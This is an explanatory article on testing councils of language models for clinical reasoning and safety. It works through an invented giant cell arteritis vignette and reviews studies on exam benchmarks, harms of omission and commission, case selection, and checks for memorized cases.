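# Councils of language models for clinical reasoning and safety, tested on case vignettes

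## What a council of language models is and what a clinical vignette asks of it

A council of language models is a group of AI systems, or several copies of one system, that work on the same question, exchange their answers and return one joint answer. Each model or copy is called a member. In medicine, researchers test councils mainly on vignettes, which are written patient cases that call for a free-text answer instead of a choice among options. They try councils because a single model can write a fluent, well-ordered answer that misses a dangerous disease or leaves out an urgent treatment, and the reader may have no way to notice. They hope the other members will catch such mistakes.

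### An example case

A short invented vignette shows what such an answer has to contain.

> A 74-year-old woman comes to her general practitioner with a new headache over both temples that began three weeks ago. Her jaw aches when she chews, and the ache fades when she stops. Since yesterday the vision in her right eye has twice blurred almost to nothing, for a few minutes each time. She feels tired and has lost 3 kg. She takes a tablet for high blood pressure and has never had migraine. Her right temporal artery feels thick and tender. What is the most likely diagnosis, what else could explain these findings, and what should happen next?

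The diagnosis is the single most likely explanation, here giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of medium and large arteries that affects people over 50. The jaw pain is the most telling clue. Willmen, Willmen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Orofacial symptoms and diagnostic pathways in patients with giant cell arteritis (GCA)* that the inflamed arteries narrow, so the chewing muscles run short of blood when they work and recover when they rest. Doctors call this jaw claudication. The disease can also close the arteries that supply the eye. Most of the blindness and stroke it causes happens before treatment or in the first week of treatment, according to Mackie, Dejaco and colleagues in the British Society for Rheumatology's 2020 guidance, *BSR guideline on diagnosis and treatment of giant cell arteritis*. They also warn that no one symptom confirms the diagnosis, since each has other causes.

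Those other causes make up the rest of the differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the case. A reasonable list for this woman would include, below giant cell arteritis, a transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage of blood flow, which can dim one eye), migraine, a disorder of the jaw joint, and shingles. NHS Scotland's *Giant Cell Arteritis (Temporal Arteritis)* lists all of these among the conditions to consider. Each explains only some of her findings. A jaw-joint disorder would explain the pain on chewing but hardly the failing vision or weight loss, and a first migraine at 74 would not explain the thickened artery. Clinicians do still accept such partial explanations. In the six confirmed cases that Willmen and colleagues traced back, the early assessments included jaw-muscle disorder and trigeminal neuralgia, a nerve pain of the face.

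The management plan is the tests, treatments, advice and follow-up that the answer recommends. Drawn from the British guideline, a plan for this patient might run:

1. Give high-dose glucocorticoids (steroids) now. Because she has had episodes of visual loss, this can mean 500 mg to 1 g of methylprednisolone into a vein each day for up to three days, or 60 to 100 mg of prednisolone by mouth if the drip would take time to arrange.
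2. Have an ophthalmologist see her the same day.
3. Take blood for a full blood count and two markers of inflammation (C-reactive protein and erythrocyte sedimentation rate), without waiting for the results before treating.
4. Confirm the diagnosis with an ultrasound of the arteries, a biopsy of the temporal artery, or both.
5. Refer her urgently to a rheumatologist, check her blood pressure and blood sugar within two weeks, look after her bones, and tell her which symptoms should bring her back.

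The order matters as much as the content, because under the guideline no test may delay the steroids. Some details depend on whose guidance a doctor follows and when. Mackie and colleagues recommend that a specialist see every suspected case the same day if possible, and within three working days at the latest. The European rheumatology alliance EULAR presented newer recommendations in June 2026. According to *Steroid-sparing role in focus for new EULAR PMR/LVV guidance*, they set a 24-hour limit for referral when the arteries of the head may be affected. Whoever writes the reference answer for a vignette has to settle such points in advance. The reference can also include the reasoning. For *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), physicians added to every vignette the reasoning from the findings to the diagnosis.

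### Two ways for an answer to do harm

Answering a vignette doesn't affect a real patient, so graders judge potential harm, which is what could happen to a real patient whose doctor followed the answer. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) divides potential harm into two types, following an earlier test of medical models called NOHARM.

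A harm of commission comes from recommending something the doctor should not do. For example, an answer might correctly identify giant cell arteritis but recommend ciclosporin, a drug that suppresses the immune system. Mackie and colleagues advise against it because its toxicity probably outweighs any benefit. A milder example is recommending a dental splint. Two patients in the series by Willmen and colleagues received one for a supposed jaw-muscle disorder, and their symptoms grew worse.

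A harm of omission comes from failing to recommend something the doctor should do. An answer to the vignette might name the right disease and recommend the blood tests, the ultrasound and a rheumatology appointment next week, but never mention steroids. Without them, the patient could go blind before the appointment, yet someone checking the answer for false statements would find none.

Two British case reports, neither involving AI, show how a delayed diagnosis of giant cell arteritis can lead to blindness. *Preventable sight loss in giant cell arteritis* (Sheik-Ali and Suresh, 2026) describes an 86-year-old woman with headache and jaw claudication much like the invented patient's. She waited two weeks for a primary-care appointment. An emergency department used a scan to rule out a stroke, and a bank holiday added to the delay. By the time an eye doctor suspected the disease, she had permanently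 lost the sight in her left eye, though treatment saved the right. *Jaw claudication without headache* (Khan and Khalid, 2026) describes an 82-year-old man who had pain on chewing but no headache. His doctor suspected a cancer of the head or neck, and his failing vision was attributed to cataracts. An emergency department then sent him home without testing for inflammation, with an eye appointment for the next day, but he woke that morning blind in both eyes.

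An answer can contain both types of error. Advice to hold the steroids until the biopsy result arrives is an error of commission because it is bad advice, but it is also an error of omission because it leaves out immediate treatment. Misaghi and colleagues have a category for answers that do both. A grader may also have to decide whether a recommendation is an error at all. For example, the British guideline does not routinely recommend aspirin for this disease, but the woman in the report by Sheik-Ali and Suresh received it along with her steroids. She also had high blood pressure and high cholesterol, and the guideline leaves the prevention of ordinary arterial disease to other guidance.

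Most of this disappears if the same case becomes a multiple-choice question. The question might present the woman's story and ask for the best next step: (A) fit a dental splint, (B) start a migraine drug, (C) give high-dose glucocorticoids immediately, (D) book a brain scan and review in two weeks, or (E) treat for trigeminal neuralgia. A model that would never have suggested glucocorticoids unprompted can still pick C, and a blind guess is right one time in five. The model also has no chance to leave out the same-day eye examination or wrongly add ciclosporin, because no option mentions either. This is one reason exam scores are an incomplete test of a medical model.

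### Models, prompts and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to estimate how likely each possible token, meaning a word or part of a word, is to come next in a passage. To produce an answer, the software picks one token, adds it to the passage, and repeats until the answer is complete. The prompt is the text the model starts from. In the work of Misaghi and colleagues, the first prompt consisted of the vignette and a short instruction to return the one most likely diagnosis, four other possibilities, and five next steps, each in one sentence.

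Engineers often use "agent" for a model that can take actions, such as searching a database or running code. In writing about councils, it may mean only one copy of a model with its own prompt. In *Collaborative intelligence in AI*, Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built a council from five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4, named them AI_A to AI_E, and called each copy an agent. A "five-agent system" can therefore be five different models or five copies of one model.

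Five copies of one model can disagree because the software usually picks the next token at random, in proportion to the estimated probabilities. For example, after the words "The most likely diagnosis is", a model might give "giant" a probability of 0.8, "temporal" 0.1 and "migraine" 0.1 (these figures are invented). The first two lead to the same diagnosis, since giant cell arteritis is also called temporal arteritis. But in about one run in ten the answer will be migraine, and because every later token depends on the text so far, the management plan will probably be for migraine too.

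The temperature setting controls how much chance enters. At 1, which both Misaghi and colleagues and Shaikh and colleagues used, the software draws from the probabilities as the model computed them. At 0 it always takes the most probable token, which should make repeated answers identical. They can still differ, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* by the AI company Thinking Machines. Part of the cause is how busy the server is, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines wants large language models to give consistent answers every time*. So one answer from a model or a council is a sample of what it might have written.

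The randomness is also the simplest argument for asking more than once. If each of five copies has a 0.1 chance of answering "migraine", and the draws are independent, the chance that three or more do so is

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.009,$$

or about one in a hundred. But the same sum cuts the other way. On a case where the model gets the diagnosis wrong 70% of the time, a majority of the five copies will be wrong about 84% of the time. Repetition removes accidents and entrenches habits, which is why many designers prefer members from different companies, in the hope that their habits differ.

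### The main kinds of council

The simplest arrangement is a vote, in which the members answer separately and the most common answer is chosen. A vote barely counts as a council because no member sees another's work, but it takes little compute and is a useful baseline for more elaborate arrangements. Voting suits multiple-choice questions and single diagnoses better than management plans, since five plans of five steps each will seldom include an obvious majority choice.

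In a discussion to consensus, the members receive a summary of their disagreements and answer again, until they agree. Shaikh and colleagues used a separate program, the facilitator, to write the summary and ask the group a clarifying question. In a reviewer chain, one model answers and later models revise that answer in sequence. In a role-played panel, one underlying model is prompted to play several clinicians with different duties, such as proposing diagnoses or looking for reasons to doubt them.

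The last kind is peer review with a chair, which Misaghi and colleagues adapted from code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The members answer separately, then review and rank one another's anonymized answers. One model, the chair, writes the council's final answer based on all the answers and reviews.

### The tumour board as a model

Misaghi and colleagues compare their council to the tumour board, a regular hospital meeting where specialists decide together how to treat patients with cancer. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) describes the meeting as a critical decision point for the patient, especially when the standard options have run out. Because the specialists have different training, one may notice what another overlooks, and models from different companies might do the same for each other. Misaghi and colleagues call this proposed mechanism structured disagreement.

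The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the members of a vignette council all receive the same few paragraphs. At a tumour board, the radiologist has studied the scans, the pathologist has looked at the tissue and the surgeon may have examined the patient, so each has information the others lack. The models may interpret the woman's jaw pain differently, but none has extra information from feeling her temporal artery.

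### The two claims

Supporters of councils claim that they diagnose better than single models and that their answers have less potential for harm. The example case shows why these claims need separate tests. Four members might all name giant cell arteritis, so the council could not improve the diagnosis, but only one might recommend a same-day eye examination. The joint answer is safer if the chair adopts that step, but if the chair keeps only what most members agree on, the council's plan is worse than the best individual plan.

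Both claims also depend on what the council is compared with. Suppose, with invented figures again, that four members get 95, 85, 80 and 80 diagnoses right out of 100, and their council gets 90. The council beats the members' average of 85 but gets five fewer right than the best member. If a hospital could use the best model by itself, diagnostic accuracy would give it no reason to pay for the other three. If a simple vote among the four also got 90 right, the exchange of reviews would have added cost without improving accuracy.

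## Why exam scores are an incomplete test of a medical model

Much of the evidence for medical language models, including councils, comes from multiple-choice medical licensing exams. In *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. They classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mixture. An earlier review they cite found that only 5% of evaluation studies used data from real patient care. The share was higher in eye medicine, the field in which Misaghi and colleagues tested their council. Of the 187 studies in the review *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, 45 used real patient data.

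### What the answer options take away

In the multiple-choice version of the giant cell arteritis case, a model reads the patient's story and chooses from five options. A doctor who meets the woman has no such list and at first may know only that she has a headache. She may not mention her jaw, since few people would connect the two, and she can't report a thickened artery that nobody has felt. The doctor has to suspect giant cell arteritis, or at least something beyond migraine, before asking about chewing and feeling her temple. The exam question already includes these findings, so the model doesn't have to work out what to look for.

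An open-answer vignette restores only part of this. The model has to produce its own hypotheses and plan, but the writer has still chosen which findings to include. To test whether a model asks for the right information, researchers have to withhold the findings until the model requests them.

The options also let a model answer correctly when the story has gaps. If the question left out the state of the woman's vision, a model could still pick the right letter, whereas a doctor would have to notice the gap and go back to the patient. Exam questions about management usually ask for a single next step, and the mark seldom depends on getting the dose, the order of the steps and the follow-up right together.

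Exam marking also ignores confidence. When wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess can earn the mark and "I don't know" can't, so guessing is always the better strategy. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.35, and every other option less, gets the same full mark as a model that gives it 0.99, though a doctor would want to act differently on those two answers. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and researchers rarely measure it. In the ophthalmology review, 176 of the 187 studies measured accuracy and five looked at calibration or uncertainty.

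### Saturation and construct validity

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the top that it can no longer separate them. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* shows this for the Japanese medical licensing exam. Four models from 2025 (GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answered 793 questions from two years of the exam. They scored between 95.6% and 97.2%, a gap of about 13 questions, with no significant difference between any two models.

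Saturation makes it especially hard to test whether a council helps, because it leaves few errors to correct. Suppose the best single model gets 97% of 325 questions right and misses about ten. A council that corrected five of those and introduced no new mistakes would halve the errors. But if corrections and new mistakes were equally likely, five changes would all go the same way about 6% of the time ($2 \times 0.5^5$), so even this result would miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

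Harder exam questions would not necessarily fix a problem with construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A licensing exam is a reasonable measure for human candidates partly because those who pass have also examined patients, written up notes and worked under supervision, and usually have to keep doing so before practising alone. The exam checks one part of that preparation. A model can get the same score without the rest, so a score that supports a conclusion about a young doctor may not support the same conclusion about a model.

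### The council that took the US licensing exam

The study by Shaikh and colleagues shows what an exam can and can't establish about a council. They started with 376 sample questions that the exam's organisers published in June 2022 and removed 51 that contained images or tables. The remaining 325 covered all three stages of the exam, with 94 from Step 1 (biomedical science), 109 from Step 2 (clinical knowledge) and 122 from Step 3 (readiness for independent practice). The GPT-4 version they used was trained on data up to September 2021, so it had probably not seen these questions, although the researchers could not rule out later fine-tuning or close resemblance to older sample papers.

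Each of the five copies received the same question and the same instructions to restate the question, challenge its own assumptions, reason step by step and then choose an answer. When their answers differed, the facilitator led them to a consensus. For example, one exam question was about the reflexes of a healthy woman who moves from standing to lying down. Three copies predicted that the pressure sensors in her neck would become more active and two did not, so the facilitator asked the group about that point. The copies received only the facilitator's summaries, not one another's full answers, because the full text would have exceeded the model's length limit. A typical question took three to seven minutes, and some took 15.

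The council's final answers were right on 97% of Step 1 questions, 93% of Step 2 and 94% of Step 3, or 308 of the 325 overall. On most questions, all five copies were right from the start. On seven, they all chose the same wrong option, so they had no disagreement to discuss. They initially disagreed on the other 65, and the council reached the right answer on 54 of these, the 83% reported in the paper's abstract.

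In one place the paper compares the council's 94.7% with 78.2%, the share of questions that all five copies answered correctly. The average copy must have scored higher than that. A fairer comparison is with an earlier study that gave the same practice questions to a single GPT-4, which scored 88%, 86% and 90% on the three steps, or about 88% when weighted by the number of questions. A simple majority vote of the five copies' first answers scored 91.7%. So roughly half of the council's advantage over one copy needed no discussion, assuming that the different prompts in the earlier study did not matter much.

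Discussion seems to have improved on the vote. Among the 65 disputed questions, it corrected ten wrong majority answers and made two right ones wrong. If discussion were as likely to hurt as to help, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Shaikh and colleagues report that the odds of a correction were five times the odds of a new mistake, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 22.8, so the true advantage could be almost nothing or very large. The net gain is eight questions by this count but ten by the paper's overall totals.

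The council can't be compared with its best member here, because its five members are copies of one model and differ only by chance. Someone choosing between a mixed council and its strongest member therefore learns little from this study, despite the 94.7% result.

The study also can't show whether the council is safer. Every wrong answer loses one mark, whether the mistake would have killed the patient or only delayed a blood test. The copies never wrote a plan, so there were no omissions to count. The study analysed the 72 questions on which at least one copy was wrong or the facilitator saw a dispute. Of these, 26 did ask for the next step in a patient's care, and the council got 18 right. It did worst on drug questions, getting seven of 15 wrong. The differences between topics were not statistically significant, but with that many drug errors, the council needs a test that records what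 the wrong drug would do to the patient.

Even the procedure depends on the answer options. Shaikh and colleagues measured disagreement with semantic entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of different answers and $p_i$ is the share of copies that gave answer $i$. With logarithms to base 10, a split of three against two gives about 0.29, four against one gives 0.22, and full agreement gives 0. The calculation is easy when an answer is a letter. With management plans, someone first has to decide whether "urgent eye review" and "ophthalmology today" are the same answer, and whether two plans agree if one of them adds a drug. The facilitator would face the same difficulty in deciding when to stop.

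By the last round, the council's five copies agreed on every question (entropy fell to zero), including those they got wrong. On ten questions, none of the copies had the right answer at the start, and the council never found it. Shaikh and colleagues write that their findings give no evidence about performance on clinical vignettes.

### What a high score predicts

Researchers have tested in several ways whether exam scores predict performance on other medical tasks, and have mostly found that they predict it poorly. The narrowness of the exams would matter less if the scores were better predictors.

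The smallest change is to the exam itself. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked that the new option was correct, 68 questions remained. In the giant cell arteritis question, this option would replace glucocorticoids as option C. A model that can identify the right treatment should reject the dental splint, the migraine drug and the other two options, and choose C. All six models tested scored lower on the altered questions than on the originals.

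| Model | Correct, original questions (of 68) | Correct, altered questions (of 68) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 26 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had identical scores on the original questions but ended up 17 questions apart. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar patterns of answers more than their scores suggest. They may be right, but the experiment had no human comparison, and a well-trained student might also hesitate to choose "none", having learned to pick the best available option on exams. The two models built to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops in score. Newer models, many of which work this way, might drop less still. The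 result is more useful as a warning that equal exam scores can hide large differences than as a measure of how today's models reason.

Making the model hold a conversation also lowers its accuracy. Gong and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on ordinary case vignettes to 62.7% when the models had to get the information through dialogue with a patient. Their own main comparison, 84–90% on knowledge tests against 45–69% on tests of practice, is weaker evidence because the tests are different and are scored differently. HealthBench, one of the practice tests, grades conversations against criteria written by 262 physicians, so a score of 60% there does not mean the same as getting 60% of exam questions right. Some of the gap must also reflect harder tasks.

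Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested language models with real users. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each person up to two of ten everyday medical scenarios. Participants had to choose a level of care, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

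When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and people without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups did not differ significantly in identifying the right level of care. Part of the problem was that users left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many users did not include it in their final answer. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, one received the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other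 was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues tested whether exam scores would have predicted these results, using 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models usually passed, with a pass mark of 60%, but their scores had little relation to how well people did with them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated users did better than real ones, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results on individual scenarios predicted those of real people poorly.

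The models in that study date from 2024, and its participants were members of the public with no doctor to help them. A hospital council that receives a complete written case avoids most of the problems with missing information. But one result didn't depend on the users and applies directly to councils. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in almost every case but chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time. The scoring of conditions was lenient, since one match was enough, but the gap is still large. Knowing what might be wrong with a patient and knowing how urgently the patient needs help are different abilities, and exam scores mostly measure the first.

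NOHARM tests potential harm more directly, using cases drawn from questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. The December 2025 version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compares models' results on these cases with their scores on other benchmarks. Models' overall Safety scores rose with their scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions (r = 0.61), and with their ratings on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers (r = 0.64). Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in Safety associated with each measure, about 37% for GPQA-Diamond and 41% for LMArena, so each leaves more than half unexplained.

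Scores on MedQA, the medical exam, did not correlate significantly with Safety. They correlated significantly only with Restraint (r = 0.51), which concerns avoiding recommendations the patient does not need. No benchmark correlated significantly with Completeness, which concerns including everything the patient needs. That is a serious gap, because omissions account for most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found.

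Saturation is probably part of the reason MedQA scores didn't correlate with Safety. When nearly all the models in a comparison have high MedQA scores, the remaining differences are small and partly accidental, so they can't correlate strongly with anything. The multiple-choice format is a less likely explanation, because GPQA-Diamond is also multiple-choice and predicted Safety better than MedQA did. Medical knowledge may still matter for safety, but a buyer who ranks current models by their MedQA scores has little reason to expect the top one to be the safest.

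### What exams are still good for

Exams have some advantages that vignettes lack. Gong and colleagues point out that benchmarks are cheap, objective and easy to repeat, and that regulators need consistent measures. A program can mark 325 multiple-choice answers against an official key instantly. A free-text plan needs a reference answer that clinicians have agreed on, and a person or another model to judge how well the plan matches it. Both steps introduce disagreement. Newer benchmarks aren't necessarily sounder. Ten of the 39 that Gong and colleagues reviewed were described in too little detail for their methods to be fully assessed.

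Exam results are also comparable over time because the questions and answer key stay the same. The estimate that voting supplied about half of the council's gain depends on an earlier test of a single GPT-4 on the same practice questions. Few vignette studies can use an earlier baseline like this, because each tends to have its own cases and scoring method.

A medical model still needs medical knowledge. If it doesn't connect jaw pain on chewing with giant cell arteritis, it will not recommend steroids. In the council of GPT-4 copies, discussion didn't make up for missing knowledge on the ten questions that no member initially answered correctly. A low exam score is therefore a good reason to reject a candidate member, although a high score is only weak evidence that the model can be trusted.

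Old exams can also be made more useful with little work. On the original 68 questions in the study by Bedi and colleagues, the best and worst models were ten questions apart. On the altered versions they were 28 apart, and the only extra work was having a clinician check each question. Someone building a council could use such questions to see whether two candidate members make the same mistakes, which matters more than whether both score 97%. An unaltered exam would provide little evidence of this, because if two models each miss ten questions out of 325, there are at most 20 questions that either one got wrong.

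## Choosing the cases

The source of the cases limits what researchers can learn from testing a council on open answers. Researchers usually write their own cases, adapt the records of real consultations, or take difficult cases from medical journals.

### Cases written to lead to one diagnosis

Misaghi and colleagues took their 100 eye vignettes from an earlier study that shares several authors with theirs. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues, 2025) examined whether ophthalmologists would change their answers after reading those of AMIE, a medical system that Google built on its Gemini model. Five ophthalmologists in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland wrote the cases. They chose the conditions by matching the list of topics for the American Board of Ophthalmology's written exam against a standard course and a clinical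 manual.

One person wrote each vignette, sometimes outside their own subspecialty, and could consult reference works. The writer chose the diagnosis first, then supplied a history, examination findings and key test results that led to it, along with a free-text reference answer. The most senior of the five writers reviewed everything. This method gives graders a clear diagnosis to mark against and covers the field broadly, from 17 cases on children's eyes and squint to four on eye tumours.

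The set also resembles an exam. The cases have no answer options, but their topics come from an exam blueprint, and textbooks describe those topics at length. The human results are consistent with this: doctors still in specialist training put the right diagnosis first in 90% of their cases, compared with 83% for consultants and 78% for subspecialty fellows. Sevgi and colleagues suggest that the trainees were closer to exam-style learning. They also warn that such "well-posed" cases may leave out the ambiguity, additional illnesses, conflicting findings and missing data of routine care.

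An exam blueprint doesn't reflect how often doctors see each condition either. Only five of the 100 vignettes concern the lens and cataract, though many eye clinics are full of patients with these conditions. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial system called Doctorina, instead uses 150 vignettes written in proportion to the patient counts of Poland's National Health Fund. An average score over those cases should be closer to performance in a clinic, but such a set has little room for rare emergencies such as giant cell arteritis.

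In most sets of written vignettes, every patient has a disorder. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* lists this among the weaknesses of teaching vignettes, in which illness is more common and information more complete than in real clinics. A council that finds disease in healthy people would not score lower on these sets.

The reference answers have gaps too. Nine ophthalmologists compared them with AMIE's answers without knowing which was which. They judged the investigations appropriate and comprehensive in 56.0% of ratings for the reference answers and 88.7% for AMIE's. For treatments, the figures were 54.0% and 82.3%. The lower scores may partly reflect brevity, since the case authors had been asked only for their typical reasoning. Consultants still preferred the reference answer in 64% of comparisons. But if a council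 recommends a useful test that the case author left out, it may get no credit, and if both leave out the same step, a grader who relies on the reference won't notice.

### Real consultations, rebuilt

For NOHARM, Wu and colleagues started with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care from 2023 and 2024. In each, a specialist had answered a primary-care doctor's question after reading the patient's record. Three physicians read random samples from ten specialties and picked 149 cases that were detailed enough and clinically important. To protect the patients, they changed details that did not affect the question, such as exact ages, laboratory values and unrelated medicines. Specialists from different institutions then reviewed the cases, and a case stayed in only if all its reviewers approved both the case and the advice. The final set has ten cases from each specialty.

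These cases are often about how to manage a known problem. In one, a 68-year-old woman with metastatic melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised stopping the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the weaker answer, a slower infusion with protective drugs. Because her diagnosis is already settled, a council whose only strength was diagnosis would have no advantage here.

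Wu and colleagues say that their cases preserve the uncertainty, missing context and distractions of real questions. The cases do preserve more of these than a typical written vignette, but the physicians selected cases for their detail, and in 61% of cases the reviewers added missing information or made minor changes to the advice. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the added information may have raised scores. The cases also come from one medical centre's outpatient referrals, so they don't test how a council would handle hospital inpatients or simple primary-care visits.

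The other 1,000 items are variants of the same 100 cases. A language model proposed 20 changes to each case, and specialists chose ten that made it look different without changing the right advice. For the woman with giant cell arteritis, an appendix operation in her youth would be a suitable addition, but diabetes would not, because steroids raise blood sugar and her follow-up would have to change.

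All the models did worse on the variants, but the graph showing this plots each system's worst score against the number of variants, and a worst score can only fall or stay level as variants are added. Some decline would appear even if the changes had no effect and the answers varied only by chance. Clinical retrieval tools, medical AI products that search guidelines and literature before answering, declined less than general models. They may be less easily distracted by the changes, or their answers may vary less by chance. Someone building a council could separate these explanations by running the original case as many times as there are variants.

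### Published puzzles and emergency records

The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes clinicopathological conferences, in which doctors reason through a difficult case towards a diagnosis. Researchers have tested diagnostic software on these cases since the 1950s. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 143 of them. The model listed the exact diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%. It listed an exact, close or potentially helpful diagnosis in 97.9%.

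Puzzles like these can test whether any member of a council will suggest a rare disease, and whether the chair will keep the suggestion when the other members disagree. They are a poor guide to performance in ordinary care because journals choose cases for being unusual. A model that sensibly favours common diseases will do worse on them than it would in a clinic.

Scores depend on the kind of case, so if a council scores 90% on one kind and a single model scores 75% on another, the two results can't be compared. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to request the findings they needed. Most averaged above 50% on cases adapted from exam questions, but the average on published case reports was below 35%.

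Brodeur and colleagues also used the unedited records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The later model o1 and two senior physicians each listed up to five diagnoses at three points in each patient's care. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The table gives the percentage of lists with the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
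|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The differences were significant at the first two points. The comparison used only text from one elite hospital, and Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency decisions often concern urgency and immediate treatment more than the exact diagnosis. On five written management cases, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, against 34% for physicians using conventional resources. The model did not do significantly better than physicians at including diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss.

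A single model from 2024 could already match or beat physicians on many written tasks, so a council beating physicians today is almost no evidence that its members gained from exchanging answers. Testing for that gain requires comparing the council with its own members on the same cases.

### Checking for memorized cases

A model whose training data included a case may recall the answer instead of working it out. If one member of a council has memorized a case and the chair adopts its answer, the council will beat its average member, and the discussion will seem to have helped.

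The simplest protection against memorization is to use cases published after the models' training data ends. Misaghi and colleagues state that the eye vignettes appeared in October 2025, after the cutoff for every model they tested. Those models couldn't have memorized the vignettes, though their training data probably included many textbook descriptions of the same diseases. The protection is temporary because anyone can download the vignettes, and newer models may have been trained on them.

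Researchers can also check for memorization by comparing a model's scores on cases from before and after its training cutoff. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview got 79.8% of the earlier journal puzzles right and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that was not significant (P = 0.59). But these percentages imply 109 earlier cases and only 34 later ones, so the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from about 10 points in favour of the later cases to 23 points in favour of the earlier ones. The check could therefore have missed a lot of memorization. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, judged contamination unlikely but not ruled out. The study also included six cases that had never been made public. O1-preview's median score on those was 97%, which is reassuring but based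 on very few cases.

Larger comparisons do show a drop on newer cases. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,756 cases from online medical communities and found that 84% of 38 models did worse on cases from after their cutoffs. In *LiveClin* (2026), which uses recent case reports, GPT-5 fell by nearly 10 points from 45.0%. Memorization is one explanation, but newer cases may also require newer knowledge. In *LiveMedBench*, letting models look up medical information recovered much of the loss, which suggests that missing knowledge was an important cause.

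Wu and colleagues released about 30% of the NOHARM cases in June 2026 and kept the rest private. Models' scores on the public and private cases were closely correlated (r = 0.95). That alone doesn't rule out memorization, because the correlation would be the same if every model gained ten points on the public cases. The gap between public and private scores is more informative.

To learn how large a gap between public and private scores memorization would produce, the researchers deliberately exposed two models to the public cases. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the cases and expert advice in its prompt, with instructions to use the advice when it applied. They also trained MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, on 330 public items (30 cases and ten variants of each). Both models then scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the models in the main comparison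 showed this pattern. Heavy memorization is therefore easy to spot, but a model that had seen only a few cases would show a much smaller gap.

Other checks are weaker. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* notes that rewording a public case may not help, because a model can recognize the meaning without the exact words. For *EarlyDx* (2026), researchers cut hospital radiology reports in half and asked models to continue them. They compared each continuation with the real ending and with an unrelated report, since all such reports share stock phrases. A close match to the real ending would suggest memorization, but a poor match would not rule out training on the report, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

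### How well vignettes predict practice

The best evidence on how well vignettes reflect clinical practice comes from studies of human doctors. In the strongest studies, trained actors visit clinics unannounced with a scripted illness and record what the doctor does. Researchers then compare these records with doctors' answers to a vignette about the same illness.

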